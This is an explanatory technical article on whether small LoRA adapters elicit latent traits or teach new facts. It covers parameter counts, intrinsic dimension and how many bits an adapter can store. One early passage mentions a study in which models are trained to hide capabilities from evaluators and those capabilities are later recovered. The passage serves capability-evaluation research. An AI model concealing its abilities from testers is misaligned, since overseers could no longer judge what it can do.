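# Using adapter rank and parameter budgets to tell persona changes from new capabilities

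## The question and what an adapter changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually on far fewer and narrower examples than the text it first learned from. It can add something the model lacked, or make the model use, or show more often, something it already had. One proposed way to tell which happened is to find the smallest update to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that produces the behavior, and infer from its size how much the training had to add.

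Suppose two developers each fine-tune a copy of the same chatbot. One trains it on a few hundred insulting replies, and it now answers customers rudely. The other trains it on a company's unpublished price list, and it now recites the prices on request. From outside, the two changes look alike. Neither behavior appeared in tests before the fine-tuning, both appear nearly every time after it, and each fine-tune is a small file of changed weights. But the original model had already been trained on an enormous amount of rude text and could produce more, so a user might have got the same rude replies just by asking. No prompt would have produced the price list, because the prices were not in the model.

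People who test models for dangerous abilities face the same ambiguity. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can give identical scores, since a test measures only what the model does. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a hidden ability, but they would have to supply the missing information for an absent one, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study that trains models to hide abilities and then tries to recover them, people have drawn unsuspected capabilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release.

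### Base models, personas and capabilities

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first pretrain a model on large text corpora to predict how a document continues, which produces a base model. They then post-train the base model into an assistant, mostly by adjusting its parameters on dialogues so that its replies come closer to what they want.

Predicting text well requires modeling the people in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a base model to an author who has to work out what each character believes and wants. They call these characters personas. A persona is a consistent character that the model can speak as, with its own traits, tone and values. On their account, post-training elicits and refines one persona, the Assistant, from a repertoire that pretraining already built. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly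 right, much of post-training adds little to what the model learned in pretraining, and small updates should have large effects.

Elicitation is training that brings out an ability or behavior already latent in the model, as with the rude chatbot. Teaching is training that adds predictive structure, facts or skills the model did not have, as with the price list.

Capability needs a more careful definition, because a model can fail at a task it is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A disposition is how likely the model is to act in a certain way. The evaluation literature mostly calls this propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines it as what a system tends to do, in contrast to capability, which is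 what it can do.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success on a task as always rising with capability. For a disposition it uses a hill-shaped curve, because a model can have too much of it as well as too little. In one example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, but reckless and timid models both miss it, even though they may be able to do the calculation. Capabilities and dispositions together predicted models' behavior better than either alone, which is some evidence that they are separate quantities.

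### Two separate distinctions

Whether a change affects persona or capability is a separate question from whether the model already had what the change brings out. The two questions are easy to confuse in the examples of the rude chatbot and the price list, because the persona change there is a latent disposition and the capability is new knowledge. Many other cases don't follow that pattern.

A model can have a latent capability, meaning one that its ordinary answers don't show. In *The Elicitation Game*, the experimenters hid capabilities in the models themselves, so they know the capabilities are there.

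A persona can also contain new facts. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when the experimenters told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. This persona change relied on a fact the model could not have known before training and on its existing command of German. The one small fine-tune taught the fact and elicited the skill, so whether to call it teaching or elicitation depends on which part is meant.

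In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on both dispositions and facts. Some fine-tunes trained the model to take risks or to avoid them. Others trained it on distances and directions between real cities and a city identified only by a codename such as "City 12345". They then tested whether the model could name the hidden city and answer questions about it. The link between codename and city was new to the model, but its other knowledge of the city predated the fine-tuning. In both kinds of task, training a change to a single matrix in a single layer had an effect, and that change mostly pushed the model's internal activations along one direction. The small size of a successful update therefore doesn't by itself show that the update changed the model's character rather than its knowledge.

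### What a LoRA adapter does

Most of the experiments on this question control the size of an update with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to fine-tune very large models. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Each takes in a vector of $d_{in}$ numbers and puts out a vector of $d_{out}$ numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every entry in every matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W$ frozen and adds a product of two thin ones:

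$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant, which affects how fast training moves but not the count of parameters.) Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which together hold

$$r \, (d_{in} + d_{out})$$

parameters. The number $r$ is the rank: the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original.

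In a rank-1 adapter, $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. Multiplying $A$ by the incoming vector gives one number, which measures how far the input points in a particular direction. The adapter scales $B$ by that number and adds the result to the matrix's output. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix can therefore detect one direction in the input and write one direction to the output. A higher rank gives the adapter more of these row and column pairs.

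### Rank 1 is not one size

An adapter usually modifies many matrices, and its rank alone doesn't show how many. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. It has 32 blocks, each with seven large matrices. Four are in the attention part, which moves information between words, and three are in the feed-forward part, which processes each word's vector separately. The vectors passing between blocks have 4,096 entries, and those inside the feed-forward part have 14,336. Attention uses 32 heads of 128 entries each, but only 8 heads for keys and values, so the key and value matrices each output 1,024 entries.

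| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Trained parameters at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One block | | | 81,920 |

Over 32 blocks, this comes to 2,621,440 parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, uses the same counting rule and gives the total as 3 million. That is about 0.03% of the model, but it makes up 224 separate rank-one changes that work together. Bigger models have more of these changes. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-1 adapter on every such matrix in a model of 32 billion parameters, 448 in total.

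A rank-1 adapter on just one of Llama's down matrices has 18,432 parameters, 142 times fewer than a rank-1 adapter on the full set.

Other methods train far fewer parameters by fixing most of the adapter in advance. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA-XS, a variant that uses the strongest directions of the original matrix and trains only how to combine them. At rank 1, that leaves one trained number per matrix, or 224 for Llama 3 8B. The paper's own method, TinyLoRA, shares trained numbers across matrices and can use as few as one, though the reasoning experiment in the title used 13. A single number can scale a fixed pattern of rank two or more in every matrix, so an update's rank may exceed its number of trained parameters.

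Rank can also overstate how much an adapter changes. Wang and colleagues trained single-layer adapters of rank 64, which could have used up to 64 independent directions. They looked at what an adapter added to the model's activations at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The added vectors nearly all lay along the same line. A report that a behavior "needs only rank 1" means little unless it also gives the number of matrices and trained parameters.

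### The inference under test

The original LoRA paper contains an early version of this reasoning. Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks were enough to adapt GPT-3 to several language tasks. They then compared a rank-4 adapter's change to one attention matrix, halfway up the model, with the original weights. The original matrix had more weight in the directions the adapter altered than in random ones, but far less than in its own strongest directions. The adapter's change was about 21 times as large as the existing weight in those altered directions. They concluded that LoRA potentially amplifies features that the model had learned in pretraining but not emphasized.

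This is thin support for a general claim. It comes from one matrix in one layer, and a direction in which the old matrix had a little weight need not be a feature that the old model used for anything. Hu and colleagues also did not expect low rank to suffice everywhere. If the new task were in a language missing from pretraining, they wrote, retraining the whole model could certainly do better than a small adapter. Set out in steps, the inference runs:

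1. A small update can carry only a little information.
2. The behavior appeared after a small update.
3. So most of the information that the behavior needs was already in the model.

The first premise depends on how small the adapter is. Suppose the price list has 500 prices of four unpredictable digits each, or about 6,600 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3 8B could hold the whole list if it stored just a hundredth of a bit per parameter, so its success would not distinguish the rude chatbot from the price-list chatbot. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is too few to hold the list. Measurements of how much arbitrary data an adapter can hold bear on this premise, as do estimates of how much information a training set offers.

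Experiments that shrink the update until the behavior fails provide evidence about the second premise. They give only an upper bound on the update size needed, because training may fail to find a smaller solution that exists. The bound also depends on what counts as the behavior appearing. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, while recovering 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. Results also depend on which matrices are adapted. When turning questions into database queries, Hu and colleagues got 68.8% accuracy with rank 1 on the query matrices alone, and 73.4% when they adapted the value matrices too.

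Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is narrower than it may look. "Already in the model" means in the model that the experimenter started from. Ward and colleagues and Morris and colleagues both started from models that had been through post-training, so what they brought out need not date from pretraining. "Most of the information" still allows for a small new fact that changes a great deal, as with Pangolin. The three steps also don't involve personas. A small update suggests that something was already latent in the model, but other evidence is needed to show whether it was a disposition or a capability.

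The best check on the whole inference comes from experiments where researchers already know what the model had learned. *Bits That Count*, the empirical companion to the work of Donoway and colleagues, compares models with and without prior knowledge relevant to a task. It finds that reaching comparable performance takes orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching. This supports using the amount of information as a signal, but whether the number of trained parameters is a good proxy for that amount is a separate question.

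## Intrinsic dimension, the smallest subspace that learns a task

The idea of counting the parameters a task needs predates LoRA. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor et al., 2018) explains it with a toy problem. One must choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred add up to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension is the remainder, 1,000 − 990 = 10, which equals the number of conditions however many numbers there are to adjust.

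Nobody can do this algebra for a realistic neural network, so Li and colleagues estimated the number by experiment. For a network with $D$ weights, they wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

and proceeded as follows:

1. Pick starting weights $\theta_0$ and freeze them.
2. Draw a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and freeze that too.
3. Train only $z$, a list of $d$ numbers that all start at zero.
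4. Repeat with a larger $d$ until the network scores at least 90% of what it scores when training can change all $D$ weights.

Each number in $z$ moves every weight at once, in fixed random proportions. Training can therefore reach only a random $d$-dimensional slice of the possible weights, and a small slice will contain a solution only if solutions are plentiful. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line will almost certainly miss any given point, but it will hit an infinite plane unless the two are parallel. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest $d$ at which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. For a flat set, this definition gives the same answer as the subtraction in the toy problem. The solutions of a real network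 form a curved set, so a slice of the right size may still miss it. Even if the slice contains a solution, training may fail to find it.

Li and colleagues' best-known measurement is on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with 199,210 weights reached the 90% mark when they trained about 750 numbers, equal to 0.4% of the weight count. They then tried 20 networks of different widths and depths. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly gave the network more ways to reach the same result.

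### Starting from a pretrained model

Those networks started from random weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started from pretrained language models instead. They fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) on two tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

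For each model and task they ran 100 trainings, with $d$ between 10 and 10,000. The matrix $P$ was a practical problem. At $d = 1{,}000$, storing it for the largest model would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that computes $Pz$ without ever writing $P$ down. They also tried spending a few of the $d$ numbers on a separate scale for each layer, so that training could concentrate the change where it helped most. These are the smallest values of $d$ that reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score:

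| Model | MRPC, layer scales | MRPC, none | QQP, layer scales | QQP, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

The result of 207 is the source of the often repeated claim that about 200 parameters can fine-tune a language model.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimensions fell steadily during pretraining, although the training data didn't include the six datasets. Tasks that are hard for such models had higher dimensions throughout than easy ones, such as classifying reviews as positive or negative.

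A second comparison, across more than a dozen existing models, showed that larger models tended to need fewer dimensions. This evidence is weaker because the models also differed in how they were pretrained, and a controlled comparison would have cost too much. But the trend held on other datasets as well as MRPC, and Morris and colleagues later saw the same pattern in math reasoning. On MNIST, by contrast, size hardly mattered, probably because a larger random network, unlike a larger pretrained one, doesn't start with more that is useful to the task.

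MRPC's intrinsic dimension falls from 1,608 to 207 across the table, even though the task is the same in every row. The number measures how much a particular model still has to learn for the task. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret it as the length of a description of the task for someone who already has the pretrained model. For RoBERTa-Large and MRPC, that description takes less than a kilobyte.

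The architecture matters too, even without pretraining. Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 290 on MNIST for a convolutional network, which assumes that neighboring pixels are related. When they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the intrinsic dimension rose to 1,400, because the images contained the same information but no longer fit that assumption. The fully connected network, which makes no such assumption, stayed at 750.

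In *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, the number of dimensions needed also rises as the target loss gets stricter and falls as the starting loss gets lower. The intrinsic dimension of a task such as paraphrase detection is therefore defined only for a particular model, target and way of training.

### Ten parameters or ten thousand

The 2025 paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* applies this kind of measurement to the distinction between elicitation and teaching. It trains only randomly chosen parameters, which is a special case of the random subspace in which each trained number changes one weight instead of all of them. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found that training randomly selected weights was competitive with LoRA at similar parameter counts.

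The paper's measure is the share of a gap. If $S_0$ is the score of the pretrained model, $S_{\text{full}}$ the score after full fine-tuning, and $S_n$ the score after training $n$ parameters, the share recovered is

$$R(n) = \frac{S_n - S_0}{S_{\text{full}} - S_0}$$

The figures given earlier, up to 50% with 10 to 100 parameters and 95% with thousands to tens of thousands, are values of $R(n)$. The paper presents these parameter counts as upper bounds.

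A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. The reported figures make sense only if the curve runs over the logarithm of the count. Plotted against the count itself, a logistic curve through 50% at 50 parameters and 95% at 5,000 would already stand near 50% with no training at all. On a logarithmic axis the curve has the form

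$$R(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (n_{50}/n)^k}$$

where $n_{50}$ is the count that recovers half the gap and $k$ sets the steepness. Drawing it through those same two points, which lie within the reported ranges, gives a $k$ of about 0.64 and the values below. They illustrate the shape and are not measurements.

| Trained parameters | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 500 | 81% |
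| 5,000 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

On a curve like this, the ability improves gradually as the subspace grows, so the minimum size depends on the target. With the same model and data, the minimum is 50 dimensions for closing half the gap and a hundred times larger for closing 95% of it. *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* found that, for a fixed target loss, the chance of reaching it jumps from zero to one as the subspace passes a certain size. This is compatible with a gradual curve because a stricter target has a larger threshold size.

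The logistic pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes, including reasoning models, and it held even when the models were given more compute at inference. The paper proposes a deliberately simplified explanation in which each trained parameter helps encode how to access knowledge the model already has. It calls the link between parameter count and efficient access "a potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching.

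That wording is suitably cautious, because a curve measured only where the knowledge is already present can't show whether the curve for absent knowledge differs. Some of the quick early recovery may also come from learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as a short early phase separate from acquiring a capability. *Bits That Count* includes models without the knowledge, but it measures information and not just the number of parameters. The 2025 paper is also about capabilities. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) credit it with formalizing the line between eliciting capabilities and teaching them, but treat behaviors that a model can already produce, at a higher or lower rate, as a further question.

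### From "low dimension" to "already known"

A task can have a low intrinsic dimension because it is easy, even if the network has no prior knowledge of it. On MNIST, a network with random weights reached the 90% mark with 750 trained numbers. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to balance a pendulum upright, again from random weights, and four numbers were enough to solve the task completely. RoBERTa's 207 would therefore be weak evidence of prior knowledge without the higher numbers for weaker models and for earlier stages of pretraining.

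A low dimension is better evidence against another possibility, that training stored a lot of arbitrary data. Li and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 MNIST training images a random label, so the network could learn the labels only by memorizing them. They measured success on the training images, because memorizing random labels doesn't help with new ones. The intrinsic dimension rose from 750 with the correct labels to 190,000 with random ones, or 3.8 trained numbers per label. With a tenth of the images, randomly labeled, it was 90,000, or 18 per label.

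These rates give a rough estimate for the price list in the earlier example. Its 500 four-digit prices contain 2,000 digits, and each digit, like an MNIST label, has ten possible values. At 3.8 to 18 trained parameters per digit, memorizing the list would take about 7,600 to 36,000 parameters. Small image networks are a poor guide to language models, so only the order of magnitude matters. It suggests that an update of 10 to 100 parameters would probably be too small to hold the list, while the thousands to tens of thousands that recover 95% of a gap could be enough. The recovery of half the gap with a handful of parameters is therefore the part of the 2025 result that best supports elicitation.

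Comparing a task's intrinsic dimension from different starting points is more informative than any single count. When it falls during pretraining, the model has gained something that helps with the task, which could be the ability itself or only a good general representation of language that makes the ability quick to learn. The geometry of the starting point can also matter. *The Goldilocks Zone* reports that, on MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, success in a random subspace depends on how much the subspace overlaps a hollow shell of favorable weight settings. Intrinsic dimension thus depends on where training starts, even when no starting point contains any knowledge of the task.

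A high count is weaker evidence still, because every measured value is an upper bound. Adding layer scales cut BERT-Large's figure for MRPC from 2,493 to 1,037 without changing the model or the task. Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true values are probably much lower than theirs, since random directions are a crude way to look for a solution. The count also depends on the training method. Morris and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far smaller updates than supervised fine-tuning to reach a given math score. If a behavior seems to need a million parameters, the model may lack it, or the experimenter may have chosen an inefficient subspace or training method.

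The 90% threshold is a practical convention. Li and colleagues first tried to match full training exactly, but the results varied widely. Matching a very well-tuned network could take nearly all $D$ dimensions, while in other cases the restriction slightly improved performance and lowered the number. Near the top of the curve, a tiny change in accuracy also greatly changes the number of dimensions needed. Li and colleagues expected most of their conclusions to hold under a somewhat different threshold, which is plausible when the numbers are used only to rank tasks. The absolute numbers depend much more on the threshold. On CIFAR-10, a stronger type of network needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% of an older network's accuracy, and 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own. In Araya and colleagues' terms, accepting a lower score enlarges the set of solutions, and a larger set can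 never have a higher intrinsic dimension.

Studies also apply their percentages to different things. Li et al. and Aghajanyan et al. used 90% of the score reached by full training, whereas the 2025 paper on elicitation measured shares of the gap between the scores before and after training. Suppose a model starts at 50% on a yes-or-no task by guessing and reaches 85% after full fine-tuning. Ninety percent of the final score is 76.5%, which covers only about three quarters of the gap, while recovering 95% of the gap would require a score of about 83%. A strong starting model can even meet the 90% threshold before any training. One model in Morris et al. scored 88.2% on a set of math word problems before training and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. The 90% rule gives that task an intrinsic dimension of zero, although the model still had something to learn.

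Finally, a count of dimensions ignores how precisely each number is stored. In principle, someone could store the whole price list as one parameter by writing its 2,000 digits after a decimal point. Ordinary training would not find such a solution, but the count doesn't rule it out. At the usual 32 bits each, the 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large occupy 6,624 bits, almost exactly the size of the price list. Actual training uses that space far less efficiently. In the random-label experiment, it used 3.8 numbers, or about 122 bits, to memorize each label, which carries at most 3.3 bits of information.

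## How many bits an adapter can store

The random-label experiment stored less than one bit per trained number, but it used a small image network and a random subspace. We need the same figure for LoRA to judge how much new material an adapter could have added to a language model. Tan, Du and Feng measured it in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), using a method that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues developed for whole models in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025).

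### Measuring storage with random text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, turns those probabilities into a code in which a text $x$ takes almost exactly

$$\ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives the whole text. The better the model predicts a text, the shorter its code. If fine-tuning shortens the code for an English passage, the model may have stored the passage, or it may only have got better at English.

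Random text removes that ambiguity. Tan and colleagues built sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token independently from 2,048 equally likely ones. A token then carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, and a sequence carries 704. Knowing one sequence doesn't help with predicting another, and there is no general pattern to learn. If the model can encode a training sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from stored information about that sequence. They define the memorized bits of a sequence as

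$$m(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; -\log_2 Q(x) - \ell(x)\bigr)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the process that generated it, so that the first term is always 704 here. A sequence that the adapted model encodes in 204 bits counts as 500 memorized bits. Adding up $m(x)$ over the training set gives the adapter's total. They repeated the training with larger sets and took the largest total as the adapter's capacity.

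The floor at zero matters for pretrained models because they are trained on ordinary language and assign very low probability to random tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, initially needs 1,068 bits to encode a sequence that carries only 704. An adapter has to remove those 364 extra bits before anything counts as stored. When the training set was far too large for the adapter, some runs never removed them all and scored zero, although the adapter had learned something.

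Two checks support the method. The amount stored by a rank-16 adapter on a small model leveled off at 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits as the training set grew from 1.4 to 2.9 to 5.8 million bits. On random sequences outside the training set, the adapters saved less than a quarter of a bit each. Training time is a bigger source of error. Measured capacities were 14–34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, when they were still rising by 2–7% with each doubling of training time. Training may also miss denser ways to store the data, so all these capacities are lower bounds.

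### Two to three and a half bits per parameter

Tan and colleagues ran their longest experiments on a 2.2-million-parameter model they had pretrained on Wikipedia text. The last column shows their per-parameter results multiplied by the number of parameters.

| What they trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8.8 million |
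| Rank 16, all matrices | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| Rank 5, feed-forward only | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 36,864 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| Rank 8, attention only | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |

Adapters stored between half and nearly nine tenths as many bits per parameter as full fine-tuning. Higher-rank adapters stored more bits per parameter, so total storage grew slightly faster than the parameter count.

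The three adapters in the middle of the table are almost the same size, but the feed-forward one stored about 1.5 times as much as the attention one. A feed-forward adapter changes the vector at a position directly, whereas an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the gap was more than fourfold, though attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate and might do better with other settings. Prompt tuning, which trains vectors placed in front of the input and changes no matrices, stored only 0.19 bits per parameter with about 36,000 parameters. Equal parameter budgets can therefore differ in capacity by a factor of 16.

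Tan and colleagues found that an adapter didn't need pretrained features to store information, as long as the model's output scale could be adjusted. Without that adjustment, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a model with random weights, against 2.80 on the pretrained one. A model turns raw scores into probabilities, and the random model's scores were so small that no token could get more than about 2%. Encoding a token at 2% takes about 5.5 bits, so even a perfect adapter could save only half of the 11 bits per token. When they added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

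This helps explain why intrinsic dimension falls during pretraining. Pretraining doesn't increase how much arbitrary data a parameter can hold, so small updates apparently work better on pretrained models because there is less to add.

Some older results suggest the opposite. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), a pretrained GPT-2 memorized random data by training 1,000 numbers in a random subspace, while a randomly initialized GPT-2 could not memorize it efficiently. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per parameter for fully trained small models and 0.4 bits per trainable parameter for models whose weights stayed mostly random. These experiments trained different parts of the network than a LoRA adapter does, and the gap between prompt tuning and LoRA shows how much that can matter.

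The evidence is thinner for larger models, and Tan and colleagues tested nothing above 1.5 billion parameters. After 16,000 steps, rank-1 adapters on every matrix stored 2.22 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Longer training raised the Qwen2.5-0.5B figure to 2.53. The same kind of adapter stored only 0.73 to 1.32 bits per parameter on Pythia, an older family of models, after the same number of steps.

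Two earlier estimates for whole models are in the same range. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies that gave facts such as a person's birth date, university and employer. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in a form they could use to answer questions. That took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the figure fell to 1 bit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues later trained models on random tokens and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised their average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision goes unused.

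These figures vary between setups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues to a different family of small models and obtained about 0.8 bits per parameter. Two bits per parameter is a reasonable estimate for LoRA, but it could be off by a factor of two or three for a given setup.

### How much fits in an adapter of a given size

The table below applies that figure to adapters on Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the adapter file's size in bits, at 16 bits per parameter, as in the common bf16 format.

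| Adapter | Trained parameters | Bits stored at 2 per parameter | Bits in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, all matrices | 2,621,440 | 5.2 million | 42 million |
| Rank 1, all feed-forward matrices | 1,769,472 | 3.5 million | 28 million |
| Rank 1, one down matrix | 18,432 | 37,000 | 295,000 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 224 | 448 | 3,584 |
| TinyLoRA, as used for math reasoning | 13 | 26 | 208 |

The two-bits-per-parameter column reflects what training has actually managed to store, so it can be used to show that an adapter had room for something. Showing that an adapter lacked room requires the file-size column, because a better training method might store more than two bits per parameter but can't store more than the file holds.

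At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter on all matrices can store about 5.2 million bits, or 650 kilobytes. That is enough for almost 800 price lists like the one in the earlier example, or more than 150,000 random ten-digit phone numbers. The small size of such an adapter is therefore not evidence that a behavior was latent.

At the other extreme, the 13-parameter adapter could encode at most 15 of the 500 prices, and at 2 bits per parameter it would hold only about two. The adapter's frozen part can't store any of the prices, because the experimenters fix it before training on any data. An adapter this small can't supply many new facts, however much it changes a model's math scores.

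At 2 bits per parameter, storing the whole price list takes about 3,300 parameters, fewer than the 7,600 to 36,000 that the image-network experiment suggested. If all 16 bits of each parameter could store data, about 415 would be enough, but no known training method comes close to that density. The 10 to 100 parameters that recovered up to half of the gap in the elicitation experiments are too few to store the list at either density.

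An adapter's capacity is also a poor guide to how much information it stores. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition, and accuracy rose from 77% to about 95%. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters and could hold millions of bits, but with supervised fine-tuning it stored only about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and with reinforcement learning even fewer.

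### Loading adapters with facts

Random tokens are convenient for measurement, but people who fine-tune models on new knowledge use facts. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how many facts an adapter can store. Their PhoneBook dataset pairs invented names with random ten-digit phone numbers, while CounterFact contains false statements about real things, such as "Paris is in Italy". They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of facts.

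At each rank, performance held up as the number of facts grew and then dropped sharply, with the drop coming at fewer facts for lower ranks. Adapters stored the most facts per parameter at low ranks, around rank 4. As with random tokens, feed-forward adapters did better than attention adapters.

The adapter had far more space than the facts needed, even though this result looks like it ran out. A token from a vocabulary of this size carries at most about 17 bits, so 20,000 tokens carry at most about 340,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on all of Llama's matrices has 5.2 million parameters and should hold over 10 million bits. The facts would therefore have filled at most about 3% of the smallest adapter.

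Training time is more likely to be the limit. Back and colleagues trained every adapter for 1,500 steps of eight examples, or 12,000 in all. A PhoneBook entry takes roughly 25 tokens, so the smallest set has about 40 entries and the largest about 800. Each entry therefore came up around 300 times in the smallest set but only about 15 times in the largest. Allen-Zhu and Li needed 100 exposures per fact to store even 1 bit per parameter. With larger sets, the adapters had more to learn and fewer exposures to each entry, and higher-rank adapters seem to learn faster under those conditions.

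Back and colleagues' test with a larger phone book of 64,000 tokens fits this reading. One rank-32 adapter struggled to learn the book, while eight rank-4 adapters with the same total number of parameters did well when each learned its own eighth. The eight had an unfair advantage because the experimenters always switched on the adapter that had learned the right entry. But each also got the full 1,500 training steps for an eighth of the data.

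Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, give more direct evidence that such sweeps measure the training as well as the adapter. They also used PhoneBook, and counted how many phone numbers the model reproduced exactly. With standard training, a rank-32 adapter scored 47.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99.5% on Qwen3-8B. They then changed the training objective to focus on tokens the model did not yet predict with at least 50% probability, especially those around its first mistake. The Llama score at rank 32 rose to 96.1% with the same number of parameters.

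Exact recall can also underestimate how much information an adapter has stored. Suppose an adapter narrows every digit of a phone number to two equally likely candidates. It has stored 2.3 of the 3.3 bits in each digit, or 70% of the number, but guessing between the candidates would get all ten digits right only about once in a thousand tries. An adapter can therefore score low in a rank sweep even if it has stored much of the information.

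The strongest evidence that a rank-1 adapter can teach a model new facts comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025). They generated questions from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and kept those that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never answered correctly under several different prompts. They trained rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices. After ten passes through the data, the adapters had learned all the facts in a set of 500 unknown facts and 98% of those in a set of 3,000. Even at a generous 50 bits per fact, 3,000 facts take up 150,000 bits, about 4% of the 3.5 million such an adapter should hold.

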